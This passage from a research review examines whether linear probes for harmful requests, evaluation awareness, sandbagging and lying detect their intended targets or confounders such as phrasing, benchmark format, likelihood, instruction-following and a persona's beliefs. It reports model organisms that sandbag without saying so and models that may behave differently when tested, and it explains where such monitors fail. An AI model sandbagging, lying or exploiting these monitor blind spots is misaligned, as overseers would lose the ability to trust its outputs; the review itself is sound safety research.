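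Controlled rewrites gave better evidence. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained to separate the original harmful requests from harmless ones in Alpaca or Dolly were at least 98.6% accurate on the original data, but they classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten requests as harmless.

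GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes classified 83% to 100% of the paraphrases as harmless. For Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, for example, the figure rose from 20.6% to 96.0%. The content was harmless before and after paraphrasing, so the probes must have responded to something in the wording.

The table arranges these prompts by content and phrasing.

| Content | Phrasing | Prompts | Share the probes called harmful |
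|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Typical of harmful datasets | Original requests | Nearly all |
| Harmless | Typical of harmful datasets | Requests with swapped content | 63% to 92% |
| Harmless | Changed | Paraphrases of the swapped requests | 0% to 17% |
| Harmful | Changed | None | Not tested |

The experiment shows that phrasing matters a great deal, but it is weaker evidence of how much content matters. In the earlier score equation, let a be +1 for harmful content and b be +1 for the phrasing of a harmful dataset. A probe with α = 1 and β = 3 gives an original request a score of 4 and its harmless version a score of 2. With a threshold of 0 and little noise, the probe would flag every harmless version, even though removing the harm halved the score.

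Wang and colleagues also never paraphrased the harmful originals, so one of the four cells is empty. Their probes classified most of HarmBench as harmless, so they may do the same with almost any prompt that differs from the harmful training prompts, including paraphrased harmful requests. If the probes instead classified most of those paraphrases as harmful, content would have to affect their output more than the other results suggest.

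The rewrites may also have changed more than intended. GPT-4o's instructions were to substitute harmless words that sounded or looked like the originals, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. Some of the new requests are therefore probably odd English, unlike anything in Alpaca or Dolly. The paraphrases may then have corrected the English as well as changing the phrasing. Paraphrasing the original requests in the same way, or swapping the content of harmless prompts for other harmless content, would help separate these effects.

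### Whether the model represents harm

These results don't show that the models lack a representation of harm. Wang and colleagues got similar results from different layers and from a nonlinear classifier, and concluded that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. But all of these classifiers were trained on data in which harmful content and its typical phrasing always occurred together. Changing the layer or using a more powerful classifier doesn't add examples in which one occurs without the other.

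They also plotted the activations in two dimensions, and the harmful requests and their harmless versions formed a single cluster. This suggests that phrasing accounts for much of the variation between prompts. Such a plot could easily fail to show a direction along which harm shifts the activations less than phrasing does, and a probe that follows the larger shift would mostly ignore that direction.

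When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, three of the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. Wang and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the models can recognise harm and that the probes fail to pick it up. However, a model could do well on these four datasets by looking for alarming words. Asking the models about the harmless versions that fooled the probes would be more informative, but the reported check doesn't include them.

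Wang and colleagues tested their probes on harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of them as harmful. The questions come from another dataset, XSTest, so the alarming words are only one of several possible causes of these errors. XSTest also contains harmful questions with the same words, such as how to kill a person, but they used only the harmless ones.

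*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used both halves, 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts. Tsatsos trained linear probes on four models and tested the probes on types of prompt that weren't in their training data. The probes' AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93, while the best classifier given only the text reached 0.73. An alarming word alone no longer gave the right answer, so the probes must have used something else.

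The probes may be detecting something other than harm. The text classifier learned from at most 450 prompts and couldn't interpret words it had never seen, whereas the language models already had a lot of information about what words mean. A probe could succeed by distinguishing mentions of people from mentions of computer programs. On OR-Bench, a separate collection of prompts, the probes had a smaller advantage, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84 against 0.64 for the text classifier. They flagged 59% to 81% of the prompts that OR-Bench labels toxic, but also 29% to 42% of those that sound harmful but aren't. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions from Alpaca. These probes seem to respond partly to harm and partly to the appearance of harm.

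Tsatsos also found that thresholds transfer badly. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

The information a probe can detect also depends on what the model has been asked to do. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after each prompt and took the activation at the end of the instruction. They tested the probes on datasets left out of training and varied only the instruction, so they could attribute any improvement to it. Asking the model to classify the prompt as malicious or benign raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B. Asking the model to choose between "A" and "B", without explaining the letters, raised the average by 3.6 and 2.7 points, respectively. In Llama, an irrelevant sentence about the ocean made almost no difference.

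David and Fomin conclude that the request to classify matters more than the criterion. Their results for Llama fit this conclusion slightly less well, because asking it to classify by grammar raised the AUROC by 2.0 points and asking it to classify by length lowered it by 1.6. They don't claim that their probes detect harm itself. The experiment controls only the instruction, so the harmful and harmless prompts still differ in all the usual ways.

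### Crossing the format of a prompt with its purpose

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and some have looked for it by training probes to separate benchmark questions from messages people send to chatbots. But benchmark questions usually have a recognisable format, such as a question followed by four lettered options, which chat messages rarely share.

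*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) uses a four-cell grid to separate a prompt's context from its format. Context is whether the prompt is meant to test a model (evaluation) or to get help from it (deployment), and format is either benchmark or casual. The two cells where context and format align were easy to fill. Evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and deployment prompts in casual format were the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations in the ShareGPT collection.

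The conflict cells took more work to fill. For deployment prompts in benchmark format, Devbunova selected ShareGPT messages that could plausibly be turned into benchmark questions and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them as multiple-choice questions or maths problems. For evaluation prompts in casual format, Devbunova used the first line of each dialogue in MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning.

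Devbunova then dealt with two other candidate variables. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, against 113 for the ShareGPT messages, so a probe could have told them apart by length. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 bands by length and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages for each band, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind with similar lengths.

The second problem was that DeepSeek-V3 had sometimes included an answer in its multiple-choice questions. An ordinary probe classified 55% to 70% of the rewritten messages as evaluations before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards. The answers had hidden part of the effect of format, presumably because real benchmark prompts stop before the answer. The probe read the activation at the last position, so extra text at the end could easily have changed its classification.

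Devbunova trained two kinds of linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe learned only from the aligned cells, as in earlier work, while the paired probe learned from all four cells, with context as the label. The table gives the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluations at layer 24.

| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
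| MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First lines from MuTual | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | Deployment | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT messages | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe followed format almost perfectly in both conflict cells, and results were nearly the same at the other reported layers, from 8 to 31. When DeepSeek-V3 made the ShareGPT messages formal and impersonal without changing their structure, the probe classified about 0% of them as evaluations, so a formal tone does not explain the result. This is strong evidence that a probe trained in the standard way on this data detects benchmark format.

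### What the paired probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned context. The probe gave the right label in all four cells, so it didn't rely on format alone. But context is still correlated with several other variables in the grid.

The most obvious one is the prompt's source. Every deployment prompt comes from ShareGPT and every evaluation prompt from one of four test datasets. People probably ask chatbots about different subjects from those in school and university exams, and much of that difference would remain after a rewrite that keeps the original task. A probe that detected ShareGPT topics would score as well as one that detected context. Fomin's dataset classifier shows how easily a prompt's source can be identified from activations.

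The probe could also use one cue for benchmark prompts and another for casual ones. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the benchmark-format deployment prompts but not the real benchmark questions, so signs of machine-written text would separate those two cells. Among the casual prompts, a MuTual first line opens a dialogue between two people, while a ShareGPT message is usually a request to an assistant. The MuTual line no longer tests anything without the rest of its dialogue, and Devbunova calls it only an approximation of a casual evaluation.

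Length may be a third cue, because Devbunova matched it only between the two aligned cells. The MuTual lines are shorter than the ShareGPT messages, and the real benchmark questions are slightly shorter than the rewritten messages, so evaluation prompts tend to be shorter in both formats. The matching rules out length as an explanation for the standard probe, but not for the paired one.

The test results can't show which of these cues the paired probe tracks, because Devbunova tested it on a random fifth of the same four cells, where each cue works as well as in the training data.

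Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither classified any of them as an evaluation. This doesn't prove that the paired probe ignores context in general, because a harmful request reads the same whether it comes from a researcher or a criminal, and the text may contain no sign of its purpose. But both datasets exist to test models, so the result does show that the probe doesn't recognise every kind of test prompt. Devbunova notes that probes in an earlier study consistently flagged safety benchmarks as evaluations, so evaluation probes evidently learn different things when trained on different data.

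A few additional sets of prompts would separate the remaining explanations:

- Exam questions that people really pasted into a chatbot are deployment prompts in benchmark format, and no language model has rewritten them. A probe for context should classify them as deployment if the rest of the conversation shows that the user wants help, while a probe that recognises genuine exam questions would call them evaluations.
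- Questions from MMLU rewritten as casual messages would provide evaluations in casual format without changing the subject matter. The same language model should also reword the prompts in the other three cells, so that its style appears in all of them.
- Evaluation and deployment prompts from datasets that contributed nothing to training would show whether the probe depends on its original sources.

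The most direct test would keep the prompt identical and change only the surrounding conversation. For example, the same maths question could appear in a transcript from a testing program and in one from a tutoring service. The transcripts used to test the probe would need different cues from those used to train it, or the probe could succeed by learning a few telltale words. If the whole input were identical in both contexts, the activations would be too, and no probe could tell the contexts apart.

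Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, reused Devbunova's prompts but, instead of running these tests, asked language models directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation. The best AUROC among 32 runs was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, scored 0.491, slightly below chance, though it had scored 0.644 on ordinary transcripts. It tended to label both real and rewritten benchmark questions as evaluations, so its answers followed format much as the standard probe did.

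Nayan and colleagues also trained probes on ten Gemma models with a different set of contrasting prompts, then tested the probes on Devbunova's grid. At the best layer for each model, the AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.75. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the best of dozens of layers will usually score above chance even if the probes detect little. The average over all layers was close to 0.5, or chance, for most of the models. Differences between the models and training methods may explain some of the gap, but probes that tracked evaluation in general should have transferred better.

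The same study measured individual sparse-autoencoder features on the grid in Gemma-3-1B-Instruct. One feature had an average activity of 12.3 on real benchmark questions and 1.7 on the rewritten ShareGPT messages, so within benchmark format it seems to separate evaluation from deployment. But its average was only 0.04 on the MuTual lines, compared with 1.0 on the casual ShareGPT messages. In the score equation, context would get a positive weight of 2.4, entirely because of the high activity on real benchmark questions, and the interaction between context and format would be larger, at 2.9. A probe could combine a feature like this with a different one for casual prompts and classify all four cells correctly. The result shows that the concern is realistic, though the model is small and Devbunova used a different one.

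Nayan and colleagues nevertheless describe the paired probe as recovering a genuine context signal. They also argue that models represent evaluation independently of format, because a probe trained on one set of questions kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after rewrites that greatly reduced the accuracy of the models' answers. But several of these rewrites only added the same text before or after every prompt. This leaves the original differences between evaluation and deployment prompts in place, so the probe could have relied on the same cue before and after the rewrite. Only a rewrite that gives evaluation prompts the format of deployment prompts, or the reverse, can test whether the probe depends on format.

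### Removing the text that gives a behaviour away

Another way to test a probe is to remove a suspected cue. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, did this for probes that detect sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a task). In many experiments on such behaviours, the text explicitly reveals the behaviour. The system prompt may tell the model to underperform, for example, or the model may state its plan while reasoning. When the researchers filtered out this evidence, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

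Whether the filter removed a confounder or part of the variable depends on what the probe is supposed to detect. An instruction to underperform is a confounder for sandbagging, because a model can ignore the instruction or underperform without one. A stated plan is harder to classify. If a model writes that the answer is B but that it will choose C, the sentence is evidence of sandbagging and may also be part of how the model sandbags. In that case, removing the sentence from a test of whether the probe detects sandbagging at all would remove some of what the probe should detect.

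However, any evidence stated in the text is a confounder for developers who can already read it. A probe is useful to them only if it finds something a text monitor would miss. The filter makes the comparison fair, and the researchers note that such filtering is standard when evaluating monitors that read a model's output.

The result also depends on how the sentence is filtered out. If the sentence stays in the model's input and the probe only skips the activations at those positions, the model's behaviour is unchanged, but later activations may still carry some of the textual evidence. Deleting the sentence from the input and rerunning the model removes that evidence completely, but the model may also stop sandbagging.

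To avoid this problem, the study used model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a behaviour so that researchers can study it. These models showed the behaviour without mentioning it. The probe for bias had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text. The probe for sandbagging was no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered text.

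This fills an important gap in the data, because the behaviour now occurs without the text that normally goes with it. But the extra training may have changed how the behaviour arises. A model trained to give wrong answers to certain questions may do so without representing the right answer or any intention to hide it, in which case the probe would have no such representation to detect.

Further training doesn't always make a probe much worse. When Tsatsos applied probes for harmful requests to later versions of the same models, the AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Those later versions had not learned to keep a behaviour out of their text, so they are only a rough comparison.

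*The Illusion of Intent*, another ICML 2026 study, removed the most predictive words from harmful and harmless prompts, and its probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. The study interprets this as evidence that the probes count keywords, and such a large drop does suggest that they relied heavily on those words.

The figure is puzzling, however, because a probe with no information left should score at chance, and this one ranked the two classes in reverse. Perhaps the probe associated the remaining words with the opposite class, or the removal created a new difference, such as more gaps in the harmful prompts. Deleting the same number of words at random from similar prompts would show how much of the effect comes from the damage to the text. It is also hard to remove every word that reveals a harmful purpose without removing the purpose itself.

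The study's second test avoids that difficulty by comparing harmful and harmless prompts that share the same vocabulary and differ only in intent. Ordinary probes did poorly on these pairs. In a small pilot, probes trained on such pairs did substantially better. As with Devbunova's paired probe, the improvement would be more convincing if it held on pairs from a source not used in training.

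## Truth probes tested against likelihood, compliance and a persona's belief

Truth is especially hard to isolate because several other variables usually correlate with it. A language model tends to give a true statement a higher probability than a false one. The true answer is usually the one the user asked for, and the speaker usually believes it. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements could track any of these variables, and it may well do so, since lying was among the weakest of the 37 variables in the LessWrong study.

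Developers want to use lie detectors on models that are playing a character or have instructions to deceive. In such cases the false answer can be the likely one, the requested one and the one the character believes. A probe that tracked likelihood, compliance or the character's belief instead of truth would fail in the cases where developers most need it.

### True statements and likely ones

Adding "not" to a statement is a simple way to separate truth from likelihood. "The city of Paris is in France" is both true and likely. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but a language model may still give "France" a higher probability than any other country after "is not in".

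Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained small neural networks as probes on LLaMA-30B's activations, using true and false statements about several topics. The probes correctly classified 81–83% of statements about science, a topic absent from their training data. On negated science statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy fell to 37–41%. A probe that ignored the "not" would have scored about 18%, so these probes seem to have responded to it slightly. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements only to 53–60%.

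*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) measured the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability under LLaMA-2-70B. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about the locations of cities and 0.95 for translations of Spanish words, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. Truth and likelihood therefore conflict on most of the negated statements, so a probe that tracked likelihood would do badly on them.

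Negated statements can also improve the training data. If u is now the shift in the activations for truth and v the shift for likelihood, the average difference between true and false statements points roughly along u + v for affirmative statements and u − v for negated ones. Training on both therefore largely cancels v. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements about cities made probes more accurate, mainly on negated translations. Adding "x is smaller than y" statements to "x is larger than y" statements helped even on datasets with a very different structure.

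Their other control was a dataset of 10,000 passages that state no particular fact. Each passage ends with either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token (a word or part of a word), according to LLaMA-13B. If truth probes merely detected likely text, a probe trained on these passages should have separated true statements from false ones. It was accurate on the Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide, but worse than chance on some datasets where they conflict. The models' activations must therefore contain information about truth beyond likelihood. A given truth probe could still rely partly on likelihood, and negated statements are a better test of that.

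Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that failures on negated statements come from the language model, not the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. With Llama-2-7B, the AUROC was no better than 0.5 on any topic. It was above 0.5 on four topics with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. More capable models seem to represent truth more consistently, but an AUROC above 0.5 is a weak test on conflict inputs, because a probe can exceed 0.5 and still put a lot of weight on the opposing variable.

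Probes trained on single statements also did better than chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on answers to exam and quiz questions. Bao and colleagues put five worked examples before the exam questions, and making three of the five answers wrong hardly affected the probes. This is some evidence that the probes do not track likelihood, because wrong examples presumably make further wrong answers more likely, but the study did not measure by how much.

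Likelihood can also affect how well a truth probe works without indicating whether a statement is true. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to true and false statements, changed their word order, or translated them into French and Spanish, and trained new probes on the altered statements. The less likely the altered text was under a model, the worse the probes separated true from false. This happened in four families of models, and even on exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. The result looks more like an interaction than like probes tracking likelihood instead of truth, because typos make both true and false statements less likely. In such an interaction, truth would have a smaller effect on the activations when the wording is unusual.

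### Truth and common belief

Levinstein and Herrmann also object more generally that training a truth probe requires statements that researchers can label with confidence, and these are mostly statements on which informed people agree. The probe might therefore track whether a statement is commonly believed, appears in textbooks or is easy to verify. Adding contested statements might not help, because some of the labels would be wrong. If the wrong labels matched common belief, a probe that tracked common belief would score better than one that tracked the truth.

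The objection is weaker for common belief than for what scientists accept. Well-documented misconceptions are commonly believed but false, so researchers can use them to separate truth from common belief. Truth is much harder to separate from what scientists accept, because researchers take their labels from science. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish truth from widely accepted belief, as do Bao and colleagues.

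Probes trained without labels can also track something other than truth. Contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method, trains a probe to give a statement and its negation two different probabilities that add up to about 1. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on LLaMA-30B, the probes met this condition well but were only 50% to 57% accurate. In one layer, their average output was 0.99 for affirmative statements and 0.01 for negated ones, so they had learned to detect the word "not".

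### The answer a task calls for

A truthful answer is usually also the answer that the task calls for. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, separated the two with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The truth and the prescribed answer are always opposite with a rival but the same with an ally, so a truth probe trained only on conversations with allies could be tracking either.

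Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to every rival. A truth probe trained on the ally conversations then had an average AUROC of 0.006 on the rival ones. The truth can still be present in the activations when the AUROC is near 0, and a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 at the same layer. However, the second probe had about twice as much training data. It may also have read a stored copy of the secret bit, which the prompt states.

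In another experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, a small change to the training data reversed the result. Jayabahu trained two probes on ally conversations with different wordings of the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. When tested with one of these wordings, both probes were perfectly accurate on new ally conversations. But on the same rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

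### Fifteen personas

When a model plays a character, the character's beliefs become another variable that a truth probe might track. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and applied a truth probe to false claims. The person would have believed some of these claims, for instance that a luminiferous aether transmits light, and rejected others on the same topics. Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character raised the scores of the believed claims by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that this kind of role-play changes what a model says but barely changes what it represents as true.

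For every historical persona, prompting the model to play the character lowered the scores of false claims the character believed less than those of false claims the character rejected. A probe that partly tracked likelihood would show the same pattern, because a claim about the aether becomes likelier once the prompt has introduced Darwin. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track likelihood or coherence. They found that the direction separating believed from rejected claims was almost at right angles to the truth direction, so the probe isn't simply detecting what the character would say. This doesn't show how much likelihood contributes to the probe's score.

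In that study, a different language model wrote the claims, and the researchers put them in the user's message. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* instead uses falsehoods that the tested models produced themselves while playing one of 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. The final dataset has 1,486 yes-or-no questions on which a persona's beliefs conflict with the facts. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered every question twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as the persona, giving 8,916 responses. The system prompt described the persona, as in "You are a staunch flat-earther", without telling the model what to answer. A language model and then a researcher checked that the assistant's answers were correct and that the persona's answers were clearly wrong.

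The study counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief, the answer it consistently gives as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. It tests eight earlier linear probes, which differ mainly in their training data, and a version of one of them adapted to chat conversations. The AUROCs for the persona tests are averages over the 15 personas, with true answers as the positive examples.

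### Both answers under one prompt

In the first test, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe can pass by detecting which system prompt precedes the answer, regardless of the answer's content. In 83% of the pairs, the true answer was also more likely under its prompt than the false answer was under its own. Most of the earlier probes did well on this test, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 for Llama.

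To remove the difference in prompts, the researchers put both answers after the persona prompt. For example, the system prompt introduces a conspiracy theorist, and the user asks whether a film crew staged the 1969 Moon landing. One copy of the conversation continues with the conspiracy theorist's answer that the government faked it, and the other with the assistant's answer that the landing was real. Because the system prompt is the same for both, it can't indicate which answer is true.

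The shared prompt also makes truth conflict with the other variables, because the true answer is now the less likely one, breaks the instruction to play the persona, and contradicts the persona's beliefs. A probe that tracks any of those variables instead of truth should therefore do worse than chance at identifying the true answer.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) trains an earlier probe on the activation at the model's "yes" or "no" when it is asked, after each answer, whether it has just lied. In training, the system prompt tells the model to be honest or to deceive. On Llama, this probe's AUROC fell from 0.901 in the first test to 0.328 under the shared prompt.

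Inserting an answer that the model would not have given might be enough to cause a probe to make errors. As a control, the researchers put both answers after the assistant prompt, which makes the false answer the unusual one. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.991, so unusual text alone doesn't explain the drop. In both tests, the probe tended to score the answer that suited the prompt as more honest.

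### Three datasets that set truth against another variable

The shared prompt reverses several variables at once, so the researchers made three further datasets, each aimed at one of them.

Each prompt in the likelihood dataset contains a long series of quiz rounds in which wrong answers earn a point and right answers earn nothing, and nearly all the recent answers are wrong. If the next question is whether 11 is a prime number, the model is much more likely to answer "No" than "Yes". The researchers confirmed that the false answer was the likelier one in every example. However, the prompt also states the correct answer, as a "factual assessment" below each question, so a probe could pass the test by checking whether the model's answer matches the stated one.

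In the persona-belief dataset, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief. Nora, for instance, thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 and rejects 42. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora, so neither answer breaks an instruction. The researchers compare the probe's scores for 42 and 13. Both numbers appear in the prompt, so repetition alone doesn't distinguish the two answers.

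The compliance dataset pairs an easy sum with a required format. In one example, the model has to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it. If every example were like this, a probe that only scored square brackets above parentheses would have an AUROC of 0. However, the study's appendix also gives an example in which the prompt requires parentheses, the true answer is "[13]" and the false one is "(11)". If the two versions are equally common, a preference for one kind of bracket would give an AUROC of 0.5 and couldn't explain scores close to 0.

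The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
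| Similar instructions, fitted without labels | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" after each answer | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
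| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The study's new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39 on compliance, so they tended to rate a wrong answer in the right format as more honest than a right answer in the wrong format. The exception scored 0.956, but only because its developers had reversed its direction. They did this because it worked better in their own experiments, but the reversed direction was mostly wrong in these tests. With its original direction, the probe would score 0.804 in the first test and 0.044 on compliance.

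The training data explain some of these failures. The third probe in the table was trained on scientific statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. Every statement was true, so the two classes differed only in the instruction and whether the statement obeyed it. The probe had no false statements from which to learn the difference between true and false.

The compliance test omits two of the four combinations of correctness and format: right answers in the right format, such as "[13]" when the prompt requires square brackets, and wrong answers in the wrong format. A low AUROC therefore does not show whether truth has any weight in the probe's score. The missing answers would be easy to add.

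Compliance with a bracket rule also seems to predict the persona results poorly. The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt had the lowest compliance score in the table, 0.032, but still scored 0.901 under the shared persona prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe scored higher on compliance, 0.141, but only 0.328 under the shared prompt. Playing a character and following the bracket rule may affect the activations in quite different ways.

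### Training on answers that disobey an instruction

The new probe learns from simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. One third of its training data consists of affirmative statements and another third of negated ones. In both thirds, the user asks the model to state a fact, and the researchers supply a true or false reply.

The last third of the examples separates truth from compliance. In one, the system prompt is "No matter the question, always answer with No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers supply both answers and label "Yes" as honest. For questions whose true answer is "No", the system prompt requires "Yes". In all three models, the false answer that follows the instruction had more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability, so the true answer in these examples is also the less likely one.

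The perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are unsurprising, since the training data include honest answers that are unlikely and go against instructions, and the tests check the same thing with different questions. The scores under the shared persona prompt are more informative, because the training data contain no flat-earther or medieval physician personas.

However, training on disobedient answers accounts for only part of the improvement. The researchers started from the plain-text probe, which scored 0.607 under the shared prompt, and changed one thing at a time. Reading the activation at the end-of-turn token, instead of the last token of the statement, raised the score to 0.898. Putting the training statements in chat format left it at 0.885. Adding the disobedient answers raised it to 0.975, even without the chemical elements. On Llama, most of the gain came from changing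 the token at which the probe reads the activations, but the probe's compliance score stayed below 0.17 until the researchers added the disobedient answers.

The disobedient answers seem to matter more on the Gemma models, where the chat-format probe already used the end-of-turn token. That probe scored 0.668 on Gemma 3 and 0.215 on Gemma 4 under the shared prompt. The new probe, which adds the disobedient answers and the chemical elements, scored 0.900 and 0.988.

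The new probe might have learned a different shortcut, which is to treat disobedience as honesty. The honest answer always breaks the instruction in the disobedient third of the training data, and it does so again under the shared persona prompt, so a probe using this shortcut could do well on both. The control with the assistant prompt helps check for this because the true answer there is the one that suits the prompt. The new probe scored 0.978 on the control and 0.976 under the shared persona prompt, so on Llama its score depends little on whether the true answer obeys or disobeys. The researchers do not consider the control an interesting measure of reliability, but it and the shared-prompt test together cover all four combinations of prompt and answer.

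### What the persona scores leave open

Passing all three confounder tests doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on personas. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, but only 0.171 under the shared prompt. The researchers accept that they have probably not found all the confounders.

The probe's follow-up question, "Did you lie?", may explain this result. If the model is still playing the conspiracy theorist when it is asked, it may treat the claim that the Moon landing was real as the lie. Nora's prompt, by contrast, explicitly allows answers that disagree with Nora. The study does not test this explanation, but researchers could do so by varying whether the follow-up question addresses the character or the assistant behind it.

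Writing style is another possible confounder, because the true answers all come from the assistant and the false ones from a persona. On the Moon landing, for example, the assistant's answer cites evidence and expert consensus, while the conspiracy theorist's begins, "It's obvious that". Moving both answers to the same prompt removes the difference between the prompts but not the difference in style, so a probe that tracks sober prose could still do well. Rewriting the true answers in the persona's voice, and the false ones in the assistant's, would test this without changing the system prompt.

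Such rewrites would also make the true answers less artificial. A monitor would seldom encounter a conspiracy theorist who suddenly cites expert consensus. The assistant-prompt control shows that unusual answers don't always cause a probe to fail, but it can't show what a probe would do if the model stepped out of character and told the truth. Long conversations in which a model gradually drifts into a persona would provide more natural examples, and the researchers suggest studying them.

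The averages over personas also hide some weak results. On Llama, the new probe's scores under the shared prompt ranged from 0.892 for a wizard from Harry Potter to 1.000 for the conspiracy theorist. On Gemma 3, its score for the wizard was only 0.693. For all three models, the lowest-scoring persona was fictional, perhaps because the models were trained on so much text in which the facts of these invented worlds are true.

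### Whose belief makes an answer a lie

The researchers chose the model's default belief, rather than the persona's, as the probe's target. People usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a sincere flat-earther who says "the Earth is flat" is not lying. The researchers still count the statement as a lie when a model says it in that persona, because the ordinary assistant would deny it and because false information may harm a user whatever the model's reason for giving it.

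Under the shared prompt, the default belief and the persona's belief give opposite labels, so an AUROC of 0.171 for default belief is equivalent to 0.829 for the persona's belief. The "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 might therefore be roughly suitable for someone who wants to know whether the character is being sincere. A monitor based on default belief would flag every false line spoken by a novelist's villain, even when the user had asked for the villain.

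The dataset also can't separate default belief from truth, because the researchers discarded every question on which the assistant was wrong. A model that sincerely repeats a common misconception isn't lying, so a lie detector shouldn't flag its answer, though a fact-checker should. To tell belief from truth, researchers would need the discarded questions, each paired with one answer that matches the facts and another that matches the model's mistaken belief.

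## Edits to a single text: what sparse-autoencoder features respond to

Any two sets of texts differ in more than the variable being tested. A flat-earther's answers, for example, differ from an ordinary assistant's in style as well as in truth. Researchers can reduce this problem by editing one text to change a single variable, running both versions through the network, and measuring how much a feature's activity or a probe's score changes. The experiments that replaced the harmful content of requests with something harmless used this design, although the replacements may have changed more than the content.

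Edits are especially useful for testing a sparse-autoencoder feature, because its label is a guess based on the texts that activate it most. If those texts all contain step-by-step reasoning and the word "wait", the feature could track either. Deleting "wait" from reasoning, or adding it to a recipe, changes whether the word is present without changing whether the text contains reasoning.

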